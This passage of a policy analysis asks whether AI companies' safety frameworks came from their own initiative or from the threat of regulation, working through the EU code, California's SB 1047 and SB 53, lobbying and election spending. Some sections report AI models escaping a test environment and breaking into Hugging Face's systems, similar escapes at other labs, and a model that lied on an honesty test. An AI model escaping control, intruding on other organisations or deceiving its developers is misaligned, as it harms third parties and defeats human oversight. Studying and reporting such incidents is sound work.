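The law had already passed when companies were deciding whether to sign the code, so signing was not anticipatory compliance in the full sense. Companies were choosing how to show that they obeyed the law. In the terms of the pollution models, the probability of a law was 1, and companies had only to decide whether the voluntary route was cheaper.

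Most large Western developers apparently considered the EU's AI Code of Practice worth signing. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first 26 signatories, and Anthropic signed too. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region.

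xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright part an overreach. Meta signed nothing. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had taken no public position by June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found.

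Meta's refusal to sign the code does not show that it was indifferent to the law, because the Act binds Meta either way and Meta must demonstrate compliance by other means. If Kaplan was right about the code, the companies that signed accepted more than the law required, which would be some evidence for crediting them. But they may have been seeking goodwill from the officials who will enforce the Act. Companies that joined the EPA's 33/50 programme, for example, received fewer inspections afterwards.

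Mistral's record better supports the view that the threat of regulation drives voluntary safeguards. Mistral and other European firms had recently asked for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission refused, and Mistral then signed the code. Mistral had also signed the Seoul pledge, which no law enforced, and two years later it still had not published a framework. It evidently put more effort into the promise backed by law, though signing a code is also much less work than writing a framework.

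### Which differences between companies matter

Legal exposure explains companies' decisions on the EU code better than it explains their safety work in general. When the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on safety, Mistral ranked last, even though it is French and can hardly avoid European law. DeepSeek, which has less business in Europe to lose, did slightly better. Mistral may be less exposed than its location suggests, since the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to the most powerful models.

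Commercial benefit explains more of the difference between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI to businesses, which want evidence that a product is safe, and they took the top places in Wang and colleagues' study (Amazon tied with Meta). Apple makes most of its money from devices and came last, although it had signed less than six months before evidence collection ended. IBM fits this explanation less well, because its customers are businesses too and it scored only 53%. Companies that sell AI to businesses also have lawyers and compliance staff who can record what they do, so part of their lead may come from better documentation.

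Founding missions could explain which companies moved first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described safety as part of their purpose from early on, and they published the first three frameworks before anyone asked for a public pledge in Seoul. They also took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. xAI is a counterexample. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade and told a jury in 2026 that it "could kill us all", but the ranking's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

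Meta is a useful case because its leadership changed. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had been among the industry's strongest sceptics about existential risk. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang, who had written about AI helping people build bioweapons, in charge of its main AI effort, and LeCun left that November. Meta later expanded its framework to cover more catastrophic risks and rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking. The new leaders may deserve the credit, but the threat of regulation changed at about the same time. The institute notes that five American developers, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as deadlines under US and European law approached.

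There is less evidence about pressure from staff. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. By June 2026 it counted six current Anthropic employees among the signatories, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, but none from Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Concerned employees therefore seem to be more common, or freer to speak, at the companies that do most about safety. But the numbers are tiny, and a company with a safety mission will attract such employees anyway. Z.ai's chief executive signed, yet the company has never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

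There are too few companies to separate these explanations statistically. If founding mission had no connection with the ranking, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still take the top three of nine places by chance about once in 84 times. If we count xAI as a fourth company with a safety mission, a result at least as favourable would occur by chance about once in 18 times. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how we classify xAI, and nobody decided that before seeing the ranking. The three leaders also had far more money and more capable models than most of the others, and they faced more political scrutiny, so even a firm correlation with mission could reflect any of those differences.

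## California's bills and the writing of company practice into law

Another way to test the two readings is to compare the wording of companies' policies with that of the laws that followed. California offers the best material because its legislature passed two AI safety bills about a year apart, and several companies wrote letters about what the first one should say.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener outlined an AI safety law in a placeholder bill, SB 294, in September 2023, and introduced a full bill, SB 1047, the following February. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, it would have required the developer of such a model to:

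- write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", meaning a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more
- be able to turn the model off, as Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains
- pay for a yearly outside audit
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
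- let employees report dangers without retaliation.

A first violation that caused harm could have cost the developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or roughly $10 million for the smallest models covered.

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill as it stood. That version would have let the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred, and created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on what plans should contain. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to publish a plan but let them decide what it contained. Under its proposal, a developer whose plan fell short of best practice would share liability for any catastrophe that resulted.

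A committee made some of these changes in August. It dropped the proposed agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, oversight would instead go to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had suggested, and that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain of this.

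On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the country needed federal rules and that the bill could slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision in its letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, ThePrint reports, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead. Former OpenAI employees supported the bill and warned state leaders in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build more general AI might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks.

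OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks much like the protocol that SB 1047 would have required. Writing one would have taken them little work, so they probably objected to the rest of the bill, such as the audits and the liability, or to the prospect of every state passing its own version. SB 1047 was therefore a threat even to companies that already did what its central clause required.

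Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". His message gave companies little reason to think the threat of regulation was over.

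### What companies did while the bill was pending

If SB 1047 prompted companies to adopt safeguards, some should have changed their conduct between February and September 2024. Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver published their first frameworks in those months, but the Seoul summit in May is at least as good an explanation. Naver does most of its business in South Korea and had little reason to worry about a California law. Magic was a start-up, and the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

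Meta is a better test. It is based in California, trains very large models and had no framework when the bill appeared. It wrote to Wiener about its concerns and published no framework until February 2025, four months after the veto and just before the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. This timing is only weak evidence against the idea that SB 1047 drove companies to adopt frameworks, because frameworks take time to write. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that its leaders, including its chief executive, spent several months drafting and refining theirs. Meta could have started in the summer of 2024 because of the bill and finished after the veto.

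The clearest change came on 29 August, the day after the bill passed the State Assembly, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their models before release. The agreements fit OpenAI's argument that AI safety was a federal matter, and Newsom mentioned the institute's work in his veto message. But Sam Altman had said publicly at the start of August that OpenAI was working on such an agreement, and Anthropic signed its own just after telling Newsom that SB 1047 was probably worth having. OpenAI may have been trying in part to forestall the bill, but Anthropic evidently had other motives.

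We can also look for promises that resemble the less common parts of the bill. Many companies had reasons to publish risk thresholds, but few promised yearly outside audits. On 15 October 2024, just over two weeks after the veto, Anthropic published a new edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's procedures. Anthropic could have dropped this promise after the veto, so publishing it is some evidence that the company deserves the credit. But Anthropic might also have wanted to be ready for the next bill, which the governor had more or less announced in his veto message.

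### From the veto to SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom enlisted experts to advise the state on AI rules. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk because they have most of the technical expertise. The law also requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check.

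Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, the month after the expert report, he added a duty to publish safety protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). The legislature last amended the bill on 5 September. Anthropic endorsed it three days later, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates that Anthropic said had "plagued" SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

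SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for in July 2024. Anthropic had wanted companies to have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days. It had also suggested that companies publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, and SB 53 lets them redact their documents if they keep what they remove for five years. As Anthropic had proposed, the law also lets each company decide what its plan contains, creates no agency for frontier models and limits its special whistleblower protection to employees.

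On liability, at least, SB 53 requires less of developers than Anthropic, a leading developer, had proposed. Anthropic had asked that courts consider the quality of a developer's plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe, but the law contains no such clause. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away.

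The companies therefore influenced the law through lobbying as well as example. The 15-day deadline didn't come from any company's safety framework, but it did appear in Anthropic's letter. Others may have asked for the same changes, so we can't be sure that the letter led to them.

SB 53 also has the limitation that Newsom gave as his reason for vetoing SB 1047. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature states in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The main difference between the two bills is how much they would cost a large developer, which suggests that cost mattered more to the outcome than Newsom admitted in his veto message.

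### SB 53 clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, an AI model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The table compares the law's main duties with what companies already did. "Strengthened" means that some companies had a similar practice but the law added a deadline, a wider scope or a penalty.

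| Duty in SB 53 | Company practice before the law | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with risk thresholds and measures to reduce the risks | Twelve developers had published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds | Copied |
| Describe how the company secures unreleased model weights | The White House signatories had promised to protect them in 2023, and several frameworks covered them | Copied |
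| Describe how the company uses outside evaluators | OpenAI and Anthropic already used them | Copied |
| Publish a report with each new model | System cards were common but sometimes late | Strengthened: due by the time of release |
| Publish changes to the framework | Some companies listed their changes | Strengthened: within 30 days, with a justification |
| Follow the framework | Companies promised to, with no penalty | Strengthened: up to $1 million per violation |
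| Describe how the company manages risks from models it uses internally | Some frameworks touched on these risks | Strengthened: every framework must cover them |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches | Strengthened: a ban on retaliation, and monthly updates for the person who reported |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | None | New |
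| Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | General promises to share information about risks | New |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None, though consumer law already covered deception | New |

The legislature acknowledged that it had copied company practice, writing in one of the law's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily" made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The clause on reports for new models lets a company comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card. Developers had invented those documents years earlier, so this part of the law comes directly from company practice.

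The copied clauses require less than they appear to. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could openly describe a weak approach and still comply.

SB 53's deadline for model reports is more demanding, since a new frontier model's report must appear no later than the model. In March 2025, by contrast, Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model card.

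Anthropic's claim that the bill would formalise what companies were doing is therefore accurate for the main documents. But a year earlier, Anthropic had written to Newsom that some companies had not adopted such policies, that others had been vague about them, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. In the July letter, Anthropic also repeated Amodei's 2023 argument to the Senate that private action was not enough. These statements support the company reading much better for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

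### Which came first, the practice or the threat?

A company may have written its policy in response to an earlier bill, even if a later law copied that policy. Legislators have reasons to copy it either way. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, says supporters could get such laws passed only by working with the industry's existing approach. Suppose legislators would copy a policy 90% of the time if the company wrote it unprompted, and 80% of the time if an earlier bill had prompted it. Finding that a law copied the policy would then multiply the odds that the company wrote it unprompted by only 1.125 (90 divided by 80).

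Anthropic published its policy six days after Wiener announced SB 294, but it had spent months on the draft, so the placeholder bill cannot have inspired it. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. California's legislators therefore borrowed the idea from the companies and from METR, which had helped design it, although federal and European officials may already have put pressure on the companies.

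Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which followed Anthropic and OpenAI, are weaker evidence that companies deserve the credit. They published their first frameworks just before the Seoul deadline in February 2025. SB 1047 had failed by then and SB 53 did not yet include a similar duty, but after Newsom's veto message, and with his experts still at work, a company could reasonably expect California to require a framework soon.

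The duties marked "new" help show what voluntary action had left out. No developer had been sending a state government regular summaries of the risks from models it used internally. No state office existed to receive confidential reports, but a company could have published such summaries itself. The White House signatories had promised in 2023 to share information about risks, but two years later they still had no fixed deadline for telling a government about a serious incident. California's government has a better claim to credit for these practices than the companies do.

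### What a company may later drop

Before 2026 a developer could break its own framework at little legal risk, unless a regulator decided that it had deceived the public. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, which in August 2025 published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Today, under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if a large developer broke its framework in this way with a model big enough for the law to cover.

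The largest possible penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company covered by the full set of duties. A developer that expected to earn far more by releasing a model early could decide to pay the penalty. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict little early action in response to such a law, because a company that already had a framework stood to lose little. SB 1047 was less likely to pass but would have cost companies much more.

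SB 53 also allows companies to weaken their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it must follow the new version. These requirements expose a company to criticism but don't oblige it to keep any particular safeguard.

Making commitments legally binding may even lead companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as significantly thinner, since it sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

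The difference between the two documents is useful evidence because the same company wrote both under the same law. The voluntary policy went further than the law required, as the company reading predicts. But Anthropic chose not to make those extra promises legally binding, and it soon withdrew the most important one. Having two documents may have innocent reasons, since testing methods change quickly and a careful lawyer would advise any client not to turn an experimental policy into a legal duty. Gallagher sees it as a way to minimise commitments. On either view, the law secured the parts of the policy that Anthropic was least likely to drop.

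An argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a company might prefer vague wording. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and rated its cybersecurity capability as high. Gallagher writes that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has more reason to word it ambiguously and to rewrite a clear promise before the next release.

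### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They did so even though the federal government was, according to the National Law Review, trying to halt state regulation of AI.

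States borrow from one another as well as from companies, as New York's RAISE Act shows. New York's legislature passed a version in June 2025, before Wiener had added frameworks to SB 53. That version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Because of those changes, Ziosi and her co-authors can say that SB 53 inspired New York's framework, although New York's legislature had acted first.

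When Hochul signed the law, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, keeping a duty that Anthropic had argued against in California. OpenAI and Anthropic still expressed support for the law. Both companies would already have had to comply with SB 53, so a second, similar law added much less to their costs than the first had. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted the same duties without any law.

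Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 does not. In August 2024, Anthropic thought the audits in SB 1047 could work well but worried that vague instructions might distract auditors from the main safety questions. Legislators had little company practice on audits to copy, apart from Anthropic's promise of yearly reviews, so audits are a better test than frameworks of whether the threat of regulation leads companies to adopt safeguards. If developers that never paid for an outside audit start doing so shortly before the Illinois duty applies, the law will be the most likely reason.

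California returned to the subject of outside checks in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills from 2025. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. As with EPA's 33/50 programme, companies might take part to get easier treatment under existing law, without caring about safety or fearing a new law. AB 1405 would originally have required auditors to enrol with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. Without such rules, a company that chose its own auditor could choose a lenient one.

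OpenAI's position changed most. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company made this request on 21 August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin writes that OpenAI once fought SB 53, but OpenAI's 2024 opposition letter was about SB 1047.

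OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This almost exactly describes the July attack. By then OpenAI had good reason to prevent another one, and Constantin reports that it was already rewriting its own safety rules. A legal requirement to do this monitoring would therefore have added relatively little to OpenAI's work, and its competitors would have had to comply too. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the whole industry needed the rule.

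The attack is an obvious cause of both OpenAI's new safeguards and its new position on the law. The new position is poor evidence that OpenAI had come to accept regulation in general, because the company asked for a specific duty after the attack, when legislators might otherwise have written something harsher.

### Enforcement in the first year

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by the start of December 2026. The state's system for receiving reports was not ready at first, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, recommended using the contact details on the Office of Emergency Services website until it was. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential. The office will publish its first summary in 2027, with the companies' names removed.

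Constantin cites Politico's reporting that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which companies must report only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A theft of data from another company can be serious without meeting any of these conditions.

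OpenAI revealed its part in the attack anyway, but this is weaker evidence for the company reading than it looks, because Hugging Face already knew that it had been attacked. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's own account that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Silence would have been risky, because Hugging Face could have traced the attack to OpenAI and said so.

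Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He based the case on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

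Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, as much as 400 violations at that rate. The suit could still cost OpenAI more, because the state also wants a court to order the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. SB 53 gives the attorney general no explicit power to seek such an order.

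The case also shows that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences before any legislature writes it into law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed signs that its models had escaped. If a court agrees that this misled people, companies will take on more risk when they make safety claims and when they break them, even where no AI law applies.

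Much of what Bonta wants OpenAI to do resembles what the company had already promised. In August OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and building more isolated places to test its models. If OpenAI has such measures in place by the time a court orders them, the order will make an existing company practice legally binding, as SB 53 did. The lawsuit cannot have prompted OpenAI's announcement, which came before the September subpoena, but the company may have expected some kind of legal action from the day it learned what its models had done.

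## Measuring the threat that AI developers perceived

A bill cannot explain a developer's safeguards if nobody at the company expected it to pass, however strict its terms. A company may also fear a law that outsiders dismiss, because its lobbyists have heard how a governor's staff talk about the bill, or because its engineers can see that a minor clause would delay every release. Crediting the threat of regulation therefore requires evidence of how likely the company thought a law was, and how burdensome it expected the law to be, before it decided on a safeguard.

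Executives seldom publish estimates of the threat of regulation, so researchers have to infer them from what companies spend on politics, tell investors and write in private, and from what outsiders would bet.

### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending every quarter. Anthropic spent only $210,000 in 2023, the year it signed the White House commitments, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its spending then rose every quarter to $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter (Quartz, 2026), and $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third (Infobae,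 *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the latest rise in lobbying spending came as the industry faced "the prospect of greater regulation". That prospect may explain the rise, but it doesn't fit the 2025 figures well. The threat of federal regulation receded that year, yet Anthropic's lobbying rose in each of the first three quarters. Lobbying firms also earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

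Part of the increase reflects the companies' growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 at 45%. Its lobbying grew by 7%, so relative to its revenue, Anthropic lobbied less in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack than in the quarter before, even though the attack made new laws more likely.

Companies also lobby when they see something to gain. In the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on AI safety oversight, but also on copyright and on antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking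 antitrust exemptions. The companies want the exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development. A company may also pay to promote a law because it wants that law or because it fears a worse one. Anthropic, for example, has promoted its own safety bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, according to a Politico report cited in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026).

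The disclosures don't show how much lobbying was motivated by fear of regulation and how much by opportunity, because companies list the topics they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a listed topic doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a proposal. Federal disclosures also leave out lobbying of state governments, including any over state bills like SB 1047.

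Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), but it has many disputes with Washington that are unrelated to AI safety. Six large AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, 174 of them at Alphabet and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Companies also use different accounting rules. Nvidia reports its spending under a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. According to Infobae, this is why POGO's total of $7.5 million for the three companies exceeds the $5.79 million in their filings. Researchers would do better to compare each company's lobbying over time.

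### Election money

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise unlimited sums. It launched in August 2025 and had raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The launch came a month after the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws, so the donors may have been more worried about the states than about Congress.

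The AI industry's money supported both sides of the fight over regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei help to fund, says it spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour light federal regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In one New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The combined total of at least $117 million is a poor measure of how much developers feared regulation, because more than half of it supported candidates who favour stricter rules.

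Many of the donors are individuals with their own political views. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Nobody outside the family knows how much of that he gave because he feared for OpenAI.

Spending can also fall as the threat rises, as it did in the autumn of 2026. HR NEWS cites an analysis of federal records by Sledge, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, after which they largely stopped. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. In September Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the New York Times. This resembles Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which an industry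 stops trying to prevent a law once the attempt costs more than it is worth.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a prospectus that describes the risks to its business. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, eight days before the congressional elections. The description of risks fills 93 of its 335 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and is 69,800 words long by Chakravorti's count (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

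Some of those words describe a threat very different from a safety law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) explains that the possible consequences include investigations, harsher enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in public contracts and in visa decisions for staff. A measure that counts every mention of political risk would combine the fear of being punished for views on safety, which gives a company a reason to talk about safety less, with the fear of a licensing law, which gives it a reason to adopt safeguards.

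Anthropic also counts the rules it advocates among its risks, because they would raise its costs. A company that lists a law as a risk in its prospectus therefore does not necessarily want to prevent that law.

The length of the list means little, because shareholders can sue a company that left out an important risk, while a company loses almost nothing by including a remote one. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and Mowshowitz says such documents are mostly repetitious boilerplate. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* highlights a passage on the "evolving and uncertain regulatory and political environment", wording that could appear in the prospectus of almost any bank or drug company. The filing also does not give probabilities.

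It is difficult to compare Anthropic with other developers. According to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), OpenAI submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so its risk factors were not public. SpaceX, whose business includes the AI developer xAI, sold shares earlier that year, and Gizmodo found no apparent discussion of philosophical opposition to AI in SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX's executives may have been less worried than Anthropic's, or its lawyers may have written in a different style.

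Economists can turn company texts into an index of political risk. A common method is to count how often political terms appear close to words such as "risk" or "uncertainty" in transcripts of quarterly calls with investors, then divide by the length of the transcript. Dividing by length matters because a high count can still be a low rate in a long document. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* emphasizes that the word "scrutiny" appears more than 30 times in Anthropic's filing, but 30 appearances in 69,800 words would be only about one every 2,300 words.

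A series of this kind could start only in 2026 for Anthropic, because private companies don't hold public calls with investors. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years, but their executives often mean antitrust or privacy law when they mention regulation, so an index would have to count terms specific to AI safety.

### The odds on SB 1047

Forecasting sites give a dated probability that a particular law will be enacted, which the other measures lack. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have required safety protocols and yearly audits, can illustrate how a researcher would use such a forecast.

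In the forum thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a user asked why others thought a veto so likely when Governor Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. The thread mentions Nancy Pelosi's opposition, which she announced in mid-August, so it probably dates from late August or early September. By 20 September, users of the forecasting site Manifold gave a 77% chance of a veto in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* and a 23% chance that the bill would become law, either with Newsom's signature (17%) or without it (6%).

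Suppose that SB 1047 would have cost a large developer between $10 million and $100 million over its first three years, in audits, staff, legal work and delayed releases. This range is an assumption for the sake of the example, not an estimate from any source. Multiplying it by the chance of a law gives the expected cost:

| Basis for the odds | Chance of a law | Expected cost, low | Expected cost, high |
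|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's usual rate of vetoes | 85% | $8.5 million | $85 million |
| Forum question, probably around the start of September | About 50% | $5 million | $50 million |
| Manifold, 20 September | 23% | $2.3 million | $23 million |
| After the veto of 29 September | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Between the second and third rows, the expected cost falls by a little over half at both ends of the cost range. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the most that a company would pay to avoid the law falls by the same proportion. But the assumed costs differ by a factor of ten, so the size of the expected cost is much less certain than the proportion by which it fell. A developer that assumed the high cost still faced an expected cost of $23 million on 20 September, over four times what a developer that assumed the low cost faced three weeks earlier. Odds alone are therefore enough to tell when the threat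 from a bill weakened, but not which companies felt most threatened.

The zero in the last row covers SB 1047 only, and not the bill that companies could expect to follow it.

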